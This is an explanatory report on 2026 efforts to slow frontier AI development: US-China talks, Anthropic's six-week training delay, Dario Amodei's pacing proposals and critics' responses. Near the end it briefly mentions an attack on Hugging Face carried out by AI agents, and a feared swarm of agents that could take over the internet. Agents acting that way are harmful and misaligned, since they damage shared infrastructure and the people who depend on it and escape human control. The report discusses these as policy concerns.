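The United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also planned a channel for reporting AI incidents. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions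 made with AI (Rediff, 2026, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*).

That understanding concerns how armies use AI and leaves companies free to develop it as fast as they like. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, the US had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Such restrictions might lengthen America's lead and so give its companies more time for safety work, but they also give China a reason to distrust a proposal to slow down.

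### Anthropic slows down alone

Anthropic went further at the end of November, postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said it would wait longer if safety and security weren't good enough by then. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. METR was already assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices under an arrangement made in October. During the delay, Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems.

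Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also explains how one company's example might spread. He asks people who take a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them. He says a few such messages make the other companies much more interested in the practice. This gives rivals a selfish reason to copy it, so nobody has to enforce a promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The method also works best for practices that cost a company little compared with losing a good researcher, so it is less suited to a long delay, which costs a great deal.

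Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block dangerous models and would keep a much more capable new model from helping to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. It describes its voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a wait of 14 days per generation of models absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations separate self-improving AI from dangerous capabilities, in which case the wait would add 84 days, while the proposed law would add 360 to 540. He compares Amodei to someone driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour who offers to slow to 85 when he ought to stop. Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have a bill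 in Congress to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

A company that delays alone has only its own lead over rivals to use up. Still, Anthropic announced its six-week delay 11 days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A company under heavy commercial pressure can therefore delay for six weeks, but this is weak evidence of whether it would accept a year's delay while its rivals kept going.

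### Better models or a frightening incident

The more modest hope for AI is that capable systems will help people reach agreements, but in 2026 they mainly gave people a reason to want one. The July statement bases its request on the prospect of automated AI research and mentions no incident. Amodei says he changed his mind because of how fast AI was helping to build better AI and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He presents the models as the danger to be managed, and human evaluators are to check the companies' promises.

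A slowdown became more useful as models became more capable. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available at the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models were capable enough for researchers to make use of the extra time.

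The incident was probably the bigger reason that rivals spoke up together. People had argued about misaligned AI for years, but now every company could see the same event and knew that the others had seen it. One of the July signatories, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, had valued the statement for helping to create this kind of common knowledge. But the two causes are hard to separate, because weaker agents couldn't have carried out the attack. Anthropic also said that its delay in November was not a response to any incident.

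An incident can show rivals that they share a danger, but it doesn't stop them from competing. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts two precedents. In 1975, biologists at the Asilomar conference helped keep research on recombinant DNA from getting ahead of safety. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died. The AI companies have scientists like those at Asilomar, but their competition is more like Boeing's with Airbus.

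Waiting for incidents to prompt an agreement is also dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar, more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An incident can prompt an agreement only if it is serious enough to alarm rivals but still leaves them time to act, and nobody can ensure that the next one will meet both conditions.
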